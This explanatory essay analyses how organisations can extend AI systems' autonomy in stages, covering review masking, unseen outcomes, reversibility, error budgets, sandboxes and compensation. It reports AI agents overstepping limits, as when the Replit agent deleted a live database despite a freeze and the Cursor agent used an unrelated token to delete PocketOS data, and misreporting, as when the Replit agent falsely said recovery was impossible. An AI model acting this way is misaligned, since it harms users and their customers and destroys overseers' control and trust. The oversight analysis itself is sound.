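An advisory stage produces two records, one of what the system proposed and one of what happened after people had corrected it. The second usually looks much better. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If an agent is right with probability *s* and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, the work that leaves the office is right with probability:

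*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, about 84% of the finished work is right. A manager who wants 80% accuracy and looks only at the finished work might decide that review is no longer necessary, and accuracy would then fall to 55%. By Azevedo's formula, reviewers would have to keep checking at least 85% of the output to meet the target. Decisions about autonomy should therefore be based on the agent's accuracy before review. Test miles with a safety driver present the same problem, because the driver prevents the crashes that would have shown how the car drives alone.

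Even the uncorrected record depends on reviewers recognising errors, and an agreement rate of 91% doesn't show how carefully Doctronic's physicians read its recommendations.

In Utah, the physicians also used the information that the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgets to mention kidney trouble, the AI and the physician may both approve a drug that the patient should no longer take. The record will then show agreement, so the agreement rate can't reveal this kind of mistake. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the health records held by a patient's usual clinic. Physicians often renew prescriptions without such records too, so the gap isn't unique to AI.

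The system may also change between stages. A co-founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many escalations too cautious. That would be sensible if the physicians were right, but the extra renewals would come from cases that the AI had previously escalated as doubtful. The 91% and 97% figures would then no longer describe the system in use, and the company would need to repeat at least part of phase one, concentrating on the newly approved cases.

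Even if nobody touches the system, old evidence goes out of date, for instance when doctors change their guidelines. Azevedo builds this into the credit an agent gets for its record:

Credit = (*η* × skill + *δ* × prior) / (*η* + *δ*)

Here *η* is how fast new observations arrive, *δ* is how fast old ones go out of date, and the prior is the credit an agent gets with no record. With *η* = 10, *δ* = 2 and a cautious prior of zero, an agent that is right 80% of the time gets credit for 67%. If the next stage checks only a tenth as many cases, *η* drops to 1 and the credit falls to 27%. The agent is as accurate as before, but the organisation has much less evidence of it. An organisation that follows this rule may find that cutting review removes its justification for the cut. A less cautious prior would make the drop smaller.

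### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The decision someone wants to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can observe. A judge deciding on bail finds out whether released defendants commit crimes, but not whether the jailed ones would have.

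Payments have the same problem, because the company may never find out whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. Once the software blocks payments without review, the measured number of wrongful blocks may fall simply because nobody is checking for them.

The company could let a small random share of suspicious payments through to learn which are fraudulent. A payment with a 95% chance of fraud would cost $475 on average, so letting 100 through would cost $47,500 and reveal about five honest customers. Sending the payments to an analyst is far cheaper, but the analyst's opinion doesn't confirm whether a payment was fraudulent. Doctors usually can't run this kind of experiment, because nobody should renew a drug that looks dangerous just to test the software. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using differences in leniency between decision-makers. The outcomes of defendants whom a lenient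 judge released but a strict judge would have jailed can show what the stricter rule gains, provided that the two judges see similar cases.

In Utah, harm after a renewal is more visible than harm after a refusal. Doctronic must report any bad outcome of a renewal that it becomes aware of, though a hospital that treats the patient may never tell it. A patient who gives up after an escalation and stops taking the drug may not appear in any record.

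### Stepping back

The fourth premise, that a stage can be undone, requires someone to notice when the system gets worse. Suppose a system like Doctronic's renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 5% of them. The state accepts an error rate of 1% and returns the system to full review if a month's sample of 50 contains two or more errors. If the error rate jumps to 5%, this rule has a 72% chance of triggering full review in the first month. But if the rate stays at 1%, the rule still triggers full review in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year. Only a larger sample can reduce both missed increases and false alarms.

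Clustered errors are a stronger reason to step back quickly. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, studied records of coding agents, including one that tried to open a file in the wrong place and later reported that a setup step was missing when it was there. Knowing about earlier errors helped predict later ones, both in these sessions and in a separate set of 950 test runs. The first set was small, with 52 errors in the 78 sessions held back for testing, and the researchers describe the labels as provisional.

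If errors cluster, one mistake is a reason to check the next few steps more closely, and a long run of cases without errors from a calm period is weaker evidence of a low error rate than 3/*n* implies. Yan and colleagues also modelled a supervisor who can take control and hand it back, with a penalty for each switch. In simulations, a policy that responded to recent errors did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. Nobody has yet tested the policy on real work, and it assumes the supervisor sees errors as they happen.

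In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a long-running model and later restored it. Internal use is a good stage to discover a problem because the developer can withdraw the model without cutting off customers who depend on it. Withdrawal is much harder for a company that has dismissed its reviewers or whose customers have built their businesses around the system. Organisations that want to be able to withdraw a system later have to keep paying for that option, for example by retaining a few analysts who know how to check payments.

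### The cost of waiting

While an organisation gathers evidence about a system, people go without its benefits. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. Cars introduced earlier prevent deaths sooner, and may improve faster because they are in use.

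This is a serious objection to demanding near-perfection, but it assumes someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Showing a 10% improvement in the death rate would take roughly 220 deaths over more than 20 billion miles, by the same statistics that gave 275 million miles. Regulators would therefore have to allow the cars on weaker evidence, such as injuries and simulated driving, and accept some risk that the cars are less safe than human drivers. The simulations behind the objection also leave out the possibility that an early disaster turns the public against the technology and delays it for everyone.

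The harm from delaying the next stage depends on what people already get from the current one. Doctronic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if those figures are right, they are a poor reason to hurry into phase two, because patients in phase one can already request a renewal at any hour, which a physician then approves. Phase two would save the physician's time and some waiting, which matters if the service is to grow, but it wouldn't give most of these patients a drug they would otherwise lack. The state has put off measuring most benefits until later phases, so it can't yet compare them with the risk.

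### Does learning favour going slower or faster?

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether the prospect of learning should speed up or slow down adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't easily stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, a more promising technology should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology too fast.

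Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that harms are discovered only through use, so nobody learns about them by waiting. Under that assumption, faster adoption reveals problems sooner and lets regulators respond, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

If another firm is about to publish what its wrongful blocks cost, the payment company should wait and save the $160 it expects its own trial to cost. If nobody will ever publish such a figure, the company will keep paying for an analyst it may not need while it waits. But Gans's argument doesn't justify dropping the analyst everywhere at once. The trial produces about 20 wrongful blocks, which may well be enough to tell a cost of $15 from one of $60, and a full launch would provide the same information at ten times the expected cost.

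A small trial will probably miss rare disasters. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000. A larger trial would be more likely to find it, as Gans's argument suggests, but if the damage is permanent, the harm done in finding the fault may outweigh the value of knowing about it. It is better to test for the fault where it can do no lasting harm, if the test is realistic enough.

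The case for waiting also depends on whether a state can learn from another state's results. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, who can watch Utah's results without risk to their own patients and lose little by waiting. Utah can learn how the system performs only by letting it treat people, so if every state waited for another's results, no state would get this information.

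## Where mistakes are best allowed to occur

An organisation that extends its software's powers in stages accepts that the software will make some mistakes, but it can often choose where they happen. The payment company could let its software make mistakes on old payments in a test database, on a list that an analyst reads, or on the card of a customer waiting at a till. Even at the same error rate, these mistakes would differ in the harm they caused and in what the company could learn from them.

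A good place for a mistake passes four tests:

- Someone can undo it.
- Someone notices it soon.
- It harms few people who have not accepted the risk.
- It teaches something about costlier mistakes.

Few places meet all four criteria. Blocking a card by mistake in a test database harms nobody, but it doesn't show what a customer does when a card fails. Blocking a real customer's card does show this, but it harms the customer. Uber tested its self-driving cars on public roads because that was the best way to learn how they handled real traffic, but the tests endangered people who had not agreed to take part, including Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by one of the cars in 2018.

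### What it means to undo an action

An action is fully reversible if someone can restore what would have been the case without it, at no cost and before it does any harm. Hardly any real action is that easy to undo. A reversal usually leaves some harm from the time before it, the cost of the reversal itself, and some damage that it can't repair:

Expected cost of a mistake = *u* × (D + K + R) + (1 − *u*) × L

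Here *u* is the probability that someone undoes the mistake, D is the harm done before then, K is the cost of undoing it, R is the damage that remains, and L is the loss if nobody undoes it.

Suppose the payment company texts customers whenever its software blocks a payment, and releases the payment if they reply that it is genuine. Four out of five honest customers reply, and for them D, K and R come to $5. For the rest, the total is still $60, so the average cost of a wrongful block falls to $16. Replacing the analyst with these messages would cut the company's total cost per 10,000 payments from $16,300 to about $13,200.

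That assumes only honest customers reply. An undo button can also reverse correct actions, and a fraudster who controls the customer's phone can press it. If fraudsters released just seven of the 80 frauds that the software blocks, the saving would be gone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists five criteria for deciding how much autonomy an action should have: exposure to attackers, reversibility, how serious the consequences are, how urgent the action is, and how easily someone can verify it.

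Reversing a mistake can also undo correct work. Restoring last night's copy of a database, for example, removes the bad change along with everything people correctly entered today.

How reversible an action is depends partly on who has to undo it. tianpan.co's *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) recommends labelling each of an agent's tools by how reversible its effects are. The easiest grade covers actions the agent can undo itself in the same session, such as marking a support ticket as a draft. A harder grade covers actions that only another person or system can reverse. Each person whose help is needed makes D larger and *u* smaller.

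### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. A freeze on changes was in force, and Lemkin had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. The agent could reach the live data because the test version of the app used the same database, which Lemkin had not realised.

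The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. In a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduced, he wrote that "the rollback did work", although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. According to SaaStr's account, which doesn't give the length of the outage, the false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

The other case involved PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web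 addresses, but the token also allowed its user to delete live data.

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. He restored a three-month-old backup, so on Saturday morning the rental businesses had no record of many of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

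Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion only made the newer backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept copies at another site. Crane had believed that the newer backups had been deleted with the database, and many early reports repeated this. He announced on the Sunday that the data were back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

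| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Building an app | A routine job in a test environment |
| How it reached live data | Test and live versions shared a database | It found a token with very wide powers |
| First answer about recovery | "Impossible", from the agent | None after more than 30 hours |
| What came back | The deleted data | All the data, according to Railway |
| Time without the data | Not stated by SaaStr | About two days |
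| Who bore most of the disruption | The people building the app | Rental businesses and their customers |

Neither company lost its data permanently, so in both cases R was small for the data themselves. PocketOS's D was much larger. Crane had alerted Railway's leaders on X within ten minutes, so most of the two days was spent finding out that a half-hour repair was possible and getting someone to do it.

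How the agent deleted the volume also mattered. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer made the same mistake by hand and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether Railway had any copy of the live database. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and offered no recovery. Railway's forum software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had added to it. Crane's post, by contrast, drew more than 6.8 million views. The two customers' backups may have differed, but when an undo depends on reaching the right employee, *u* is much lower for someone whose complaint attracts no attention.

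Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, but a delay doesn't guarantee recovery. In July 2026, a customer who had deleted a test database by mistake reattached the volume before its deletion date but couldn't open the data, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified", and the same is true of any undo feature. An organisation that wants to know its *u* has to practise recovering from mistakes.

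### The few actions that cannot be undone

Most of what agents do is easier to reverse than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message.

| Tool calls that appeared to | Share |
|---|---|
| Be irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
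| Come from an agent with at least one safeguard | 80% |
| Have a person involved in some way | 73% |

Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications from the context of each call. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting most of the data. Where they could check, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving no person, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was involved. The 73% is therefore an upper bound. Safeguards included restricted permissions and approval requirements, but the study did not measure how well they worked.

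An outside observer can easily misjudge from a single call whether an action is reversible. Had the PocketOS deletion been made on Railway's website, it could have been undone for 48 hours. Deletions made through the programming interface were officially permanent, but this one turned out to be reversible. The sample also over-represents agents that make many small, easily undone edits to software. Counting each agent once, instead of each call, would probably give a higher share of irreversible actions.

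Even if irreversible actions are as rare as the 0.8% figure suggests, they could account for most of the harm. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of both its reversible and irreversible actions, and that a reversible mistake costs $2 to fix while an irreversible one costs $1,000. In 100,000 actions, it makes 992 reversible mistakes, which cost $1,984, and eight irreversible ones, which cost $8,000, or 80% of the total. At equal error rates, irreversible actions account for more than half the cost whenever an irreversible mistake costs over 124 times as much as a reversible one.

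Actions that can't be undone are not especially rare over a long task. If they were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are probably clustered, with some agents sending emails all day and others never sending any, but Anthropic could not check this because it could not link individual tool calls into whole tasks.

The published shares are compatible with any number of irreversible calls having had no person involved, from none to all 8,000 or so in the sample. If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, the number would be about 2,200, or 0.2% of all calls. People were involved less often in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%), which is a reason to doubt the low end of the range.

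Anthropic argues against making people approve every action, and its figures for Claude Code give this some support. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This kind of supervision suits mistakes that build up slowly and can be repaired. It would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds while Crane was at his computer. An organisation could let agents make reversible changes freely and have reviewers focus on the fraction of a percent of actions that can't be undone.

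### Drafts, chains and defaults

An agent that leaves an email in a drafts folder can be wrong without bothering the recipient. Mistakes in drafts are easy to undo and harm few people, but somebody has to read the drafts to notice them, and reviewers can miss them. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A draft also shows the company only what the agent would have sent, not how the customer would have reacted.

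A delay before an executed action becomes permanent can give it some of the advantages of a draft. Railway's 48-hour delay in deleting data doesn't inconvenience most customers, because few need their data to vanish immediately. Whether the delay helps depends on how soon someone notices the loss. The staff of a rental business will notice an empty booking system within minutes. If someone opens an archive once a year, on no particular day, the chance that they will open it while the data can still be recovered is only about one in 180, so an archive needs a longer delay. Delays are unsuitable for actions that must take effect immediately, such as a car braking.

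The common advice that mistakes in a chain of actions should happen early, when they are cheap to fix, holds only if someone finds them early. Suppose an agent prepares a report in ten steps that cost $5 each, and a mistake spoils all the later steps. A mistake at step two costs $10 to redo if someone notices it at step three, but $45 if nobody notices until step ten. A mistake at step nine that someone notices at step ten also costs $10. The cost of redoing the work depends on how many steps pass before someone notices the mistake, and the mistake's position matters only because an early one can go unnoticed for more steps.

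The calculation changes if the agent then sends the report to a client, and each wrong report causes an unrecoverable loss of $1,000. With a 3% chance of a mistake at each step, about 26% of reports would be wrong. A review just before sending that catches 90% of them would prevent about $237 of losses per report, less the cost of redoing the work. A review straight after the first step would prevent only about $27, because it would catch only that step's mistakes. The best single place for a check is therefore just before the irreversible step. But a finished report may no longer show that the agent mistook yen for dollars at the start, so the reviewer also needs to see the early assumptions.

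In payments, blocking is often easier to reverse than doing nothing, even though an organisation that does nothing can still act later. The company can release a blocked payment tomorrow, but it may never get money back from a fraudster. When a mistake becomes easier to undo, there can be good reason to accept more of them. With the text messages, a wrongful block costs $16 instead of $60, so the decision threshold for blocking without an analyst falls from 10.7% to 16 / (16 + 500), or 3.1%. The company should then block many payments that it used to let through, even though at least 89% of those will be honest.

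Lowering the threshold for blocking customers saves money only if they can get mistaken blocks reversed. If a company lowers its threshold because it has an appeals page, but doesn't staff that page, it makes more mistakes and each one costs as much as before.

### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services can use a method from site reliability engineering, which Google developed, to decide in advance how many mistakes to accept. The team sets a target, such as a service working 99.9% of the time, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. Over 30 days, that allows about 43 minutes of failure. While some of the budget remains, the team may release new features even though they might break something. Once failures have used up the budget, the team stops making changes, apart from urgent repairs, and works on reliability.

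Under the budget, failures within the limit are expected. The response to exceeding that limit is also decided in advance, before anyone has a feature they badly want to release. Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't set a failure limit that would trigger a return to full review.

Suppose the payment company allows wrongful blocks on 0.5% of honest payments, or about 50 in each batch of 10,000. With an analyst rechecking flags, the company wrongly blocks 20. With the software alone, it would reach the limit about a quarter of the way through the batch. Stopping new releases would then achieve little, because the software would go on making the same mistakes without any changes. A freeze helps more in an ordinary online service, where many failures come from changes. The payment company would instead have to reduce the software's autonomy, for instance by sending flags back to the analyst.

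A simple budget also counts every mistake equally. Making 50 customers answer a text message uses as much of it as causing 50 to miss a rent payment. Weighting each mistake by its estimated harm would help, but one irreversible loss could still exceed the whole budget. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, too fast for any monthly budget to limit the loss. Actions that can cause such large losses so quickly need a limit in the software that stops the system automatically.

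Teams are also tempted not to look for their mistakes, since a team that finds fewer keeps more of its budget. A company can reduce this temptation by having someone outside the team count the mistakes in a random sample.

A freeze doesn't work if the system can ignore it. SaaStr found that it couldn't enforce a freeze on Replit's agent because the freeze was only an instruction. PocketOS had also given its agent a written rule against running destructive commands unless someone requested them.

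### The limits of sandboxes

The usual advice is to let an AI system make its mistakes in a sandbox, a test environment with no connection to anything valuable. Both deletions happened during development work, but both agents could reach live data. SaaStr had no boundary between development and live data, while PocketOS had one, but its agent had a credential that gave it access to live data.

Replit now gives every app separate test and live databases, and its agent can't modify the live one directly. But according to Replit's documentation, changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database, including deleting whole tables, reach the live database when the user publishes the app. A mistake that was harmless in testing can then do damage, so a person should review these changes before publishing.

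AI developers have had similar trouble with their own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models in misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations. A test that affects the outside world can do more harm than a mistake in ordinary use, because testers often give systems difficult or dangerous tasks.

Poor isolation can cancel the benefit of a test. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do $100,000 of damage in live use. A test that finds half of such faults saves $5,000 on average and costs $1,000 to run, for a net benefit of $4,000. If a leak from the test would do $400,000 of damage, a 1% chance of a leak cancels that benefit. The people who run the test receive the benefit, but most of the damage from a leak would fall on others.

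A perfectly isolated test may still reveal very little. Ghanem cites work by Ding and colleagues on a model for finding security flaws in software. On a widely used set of examples, the model scored 68% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how often its warnings are right. After the researchers removed duplicated and wrongly labelled examples, it scored about 3%.

Tests can also miss mistakes because the tester and the system under test have the same blind spots. To detect this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of a model's own flaws that a checker misses by the share it misses of flaws planted independently. If the checker misses 50% of the model's own flaws and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. If ten of every 100 programs the model wrote contained a flaw, an organisation that relied on the planted flaws would expect two flawed programs to pass, but five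 would. Ghanem argues that the ratio is likely to be high when models from the same family write, defend and test software, but acknowledges that nobody has yet measured it across all three roles.

A great advantage of planted mistakes is that someone knows how many there are. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws. They also found 18 unknown flaws in real open-source software, but nobody knows what share of the real flaws those 18 represent. When a serious mistake is rare, a planted example may be the only one an organisation sees before a real one occurs.

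Some things can't be learned in a sandbox. The company can't use simulated customers to find out how many real ones would answer a text message, and the savings from those messages depend entirely on that number. It would do better to ask a few hundred real customers who have agreed to take part and been promised compensation.

### Appeals and compensation

When a mistake harms someone who never agreed to the risk, an appeal may correct it, but the person harmed has to do much of the work. Appealing makes sense only if the expected gain is worth more than the trouble. If an appeal takes $15 worth of a customer's time and has a 50% chance of success, anyone who would gain less than $30 is better off not appealing. A system can therefore do a great deal of harm through small mistakes that hardly anyone contests. Even people with much more at stake may not appeal if they don't learn of the decision.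 Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, sent accusations of fraud to online accounts that claimants no longer checked.

Compensation can return some of the loss, and it also changes what the company has reason to do. Of the $60 that a wrongful block costs, the company bears $20 and the customer $40. Suppose the company pays $40 to every customer who complains, and a quarter of them do:

| Compensation | Average cost to the company of a wrongful block | Company blocks without review above |
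|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 80.0% |
| $40 for each customer who complains | $30 | 86.7% |
| $160 for each customer who complains | $60 | 93.3% |
| $40 for every customer wrongly blocked | $60 | 93.3% |

The last column uses Chow's rule with a $4 review. If the company pays complainants exactly what they lost, it still blocks too readily, because three customers in four receive nothing. Paying complainants four times as much would correct the company's incentives, but customers who don't complain would still unfairly bear their own losses. It would also attract false claims. Paying every affected customer is better on both counts, but the company would have to look for its own mistakes and contact the people affected.

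Compensation can also come too late or go to the wrong person. Replit's chief executive promised to refund Lemkin for his trouble, according to NDTV (2025), and Lemkin was both the agent's user and the person who had lost the data. At PocketOS, the harm spread to its customers, the rental businesses, which had not chosen its coding agent or its hosting company. The travellers at their counters, who had probably never heard of any of the three companies, needed a car that Saturday morning.
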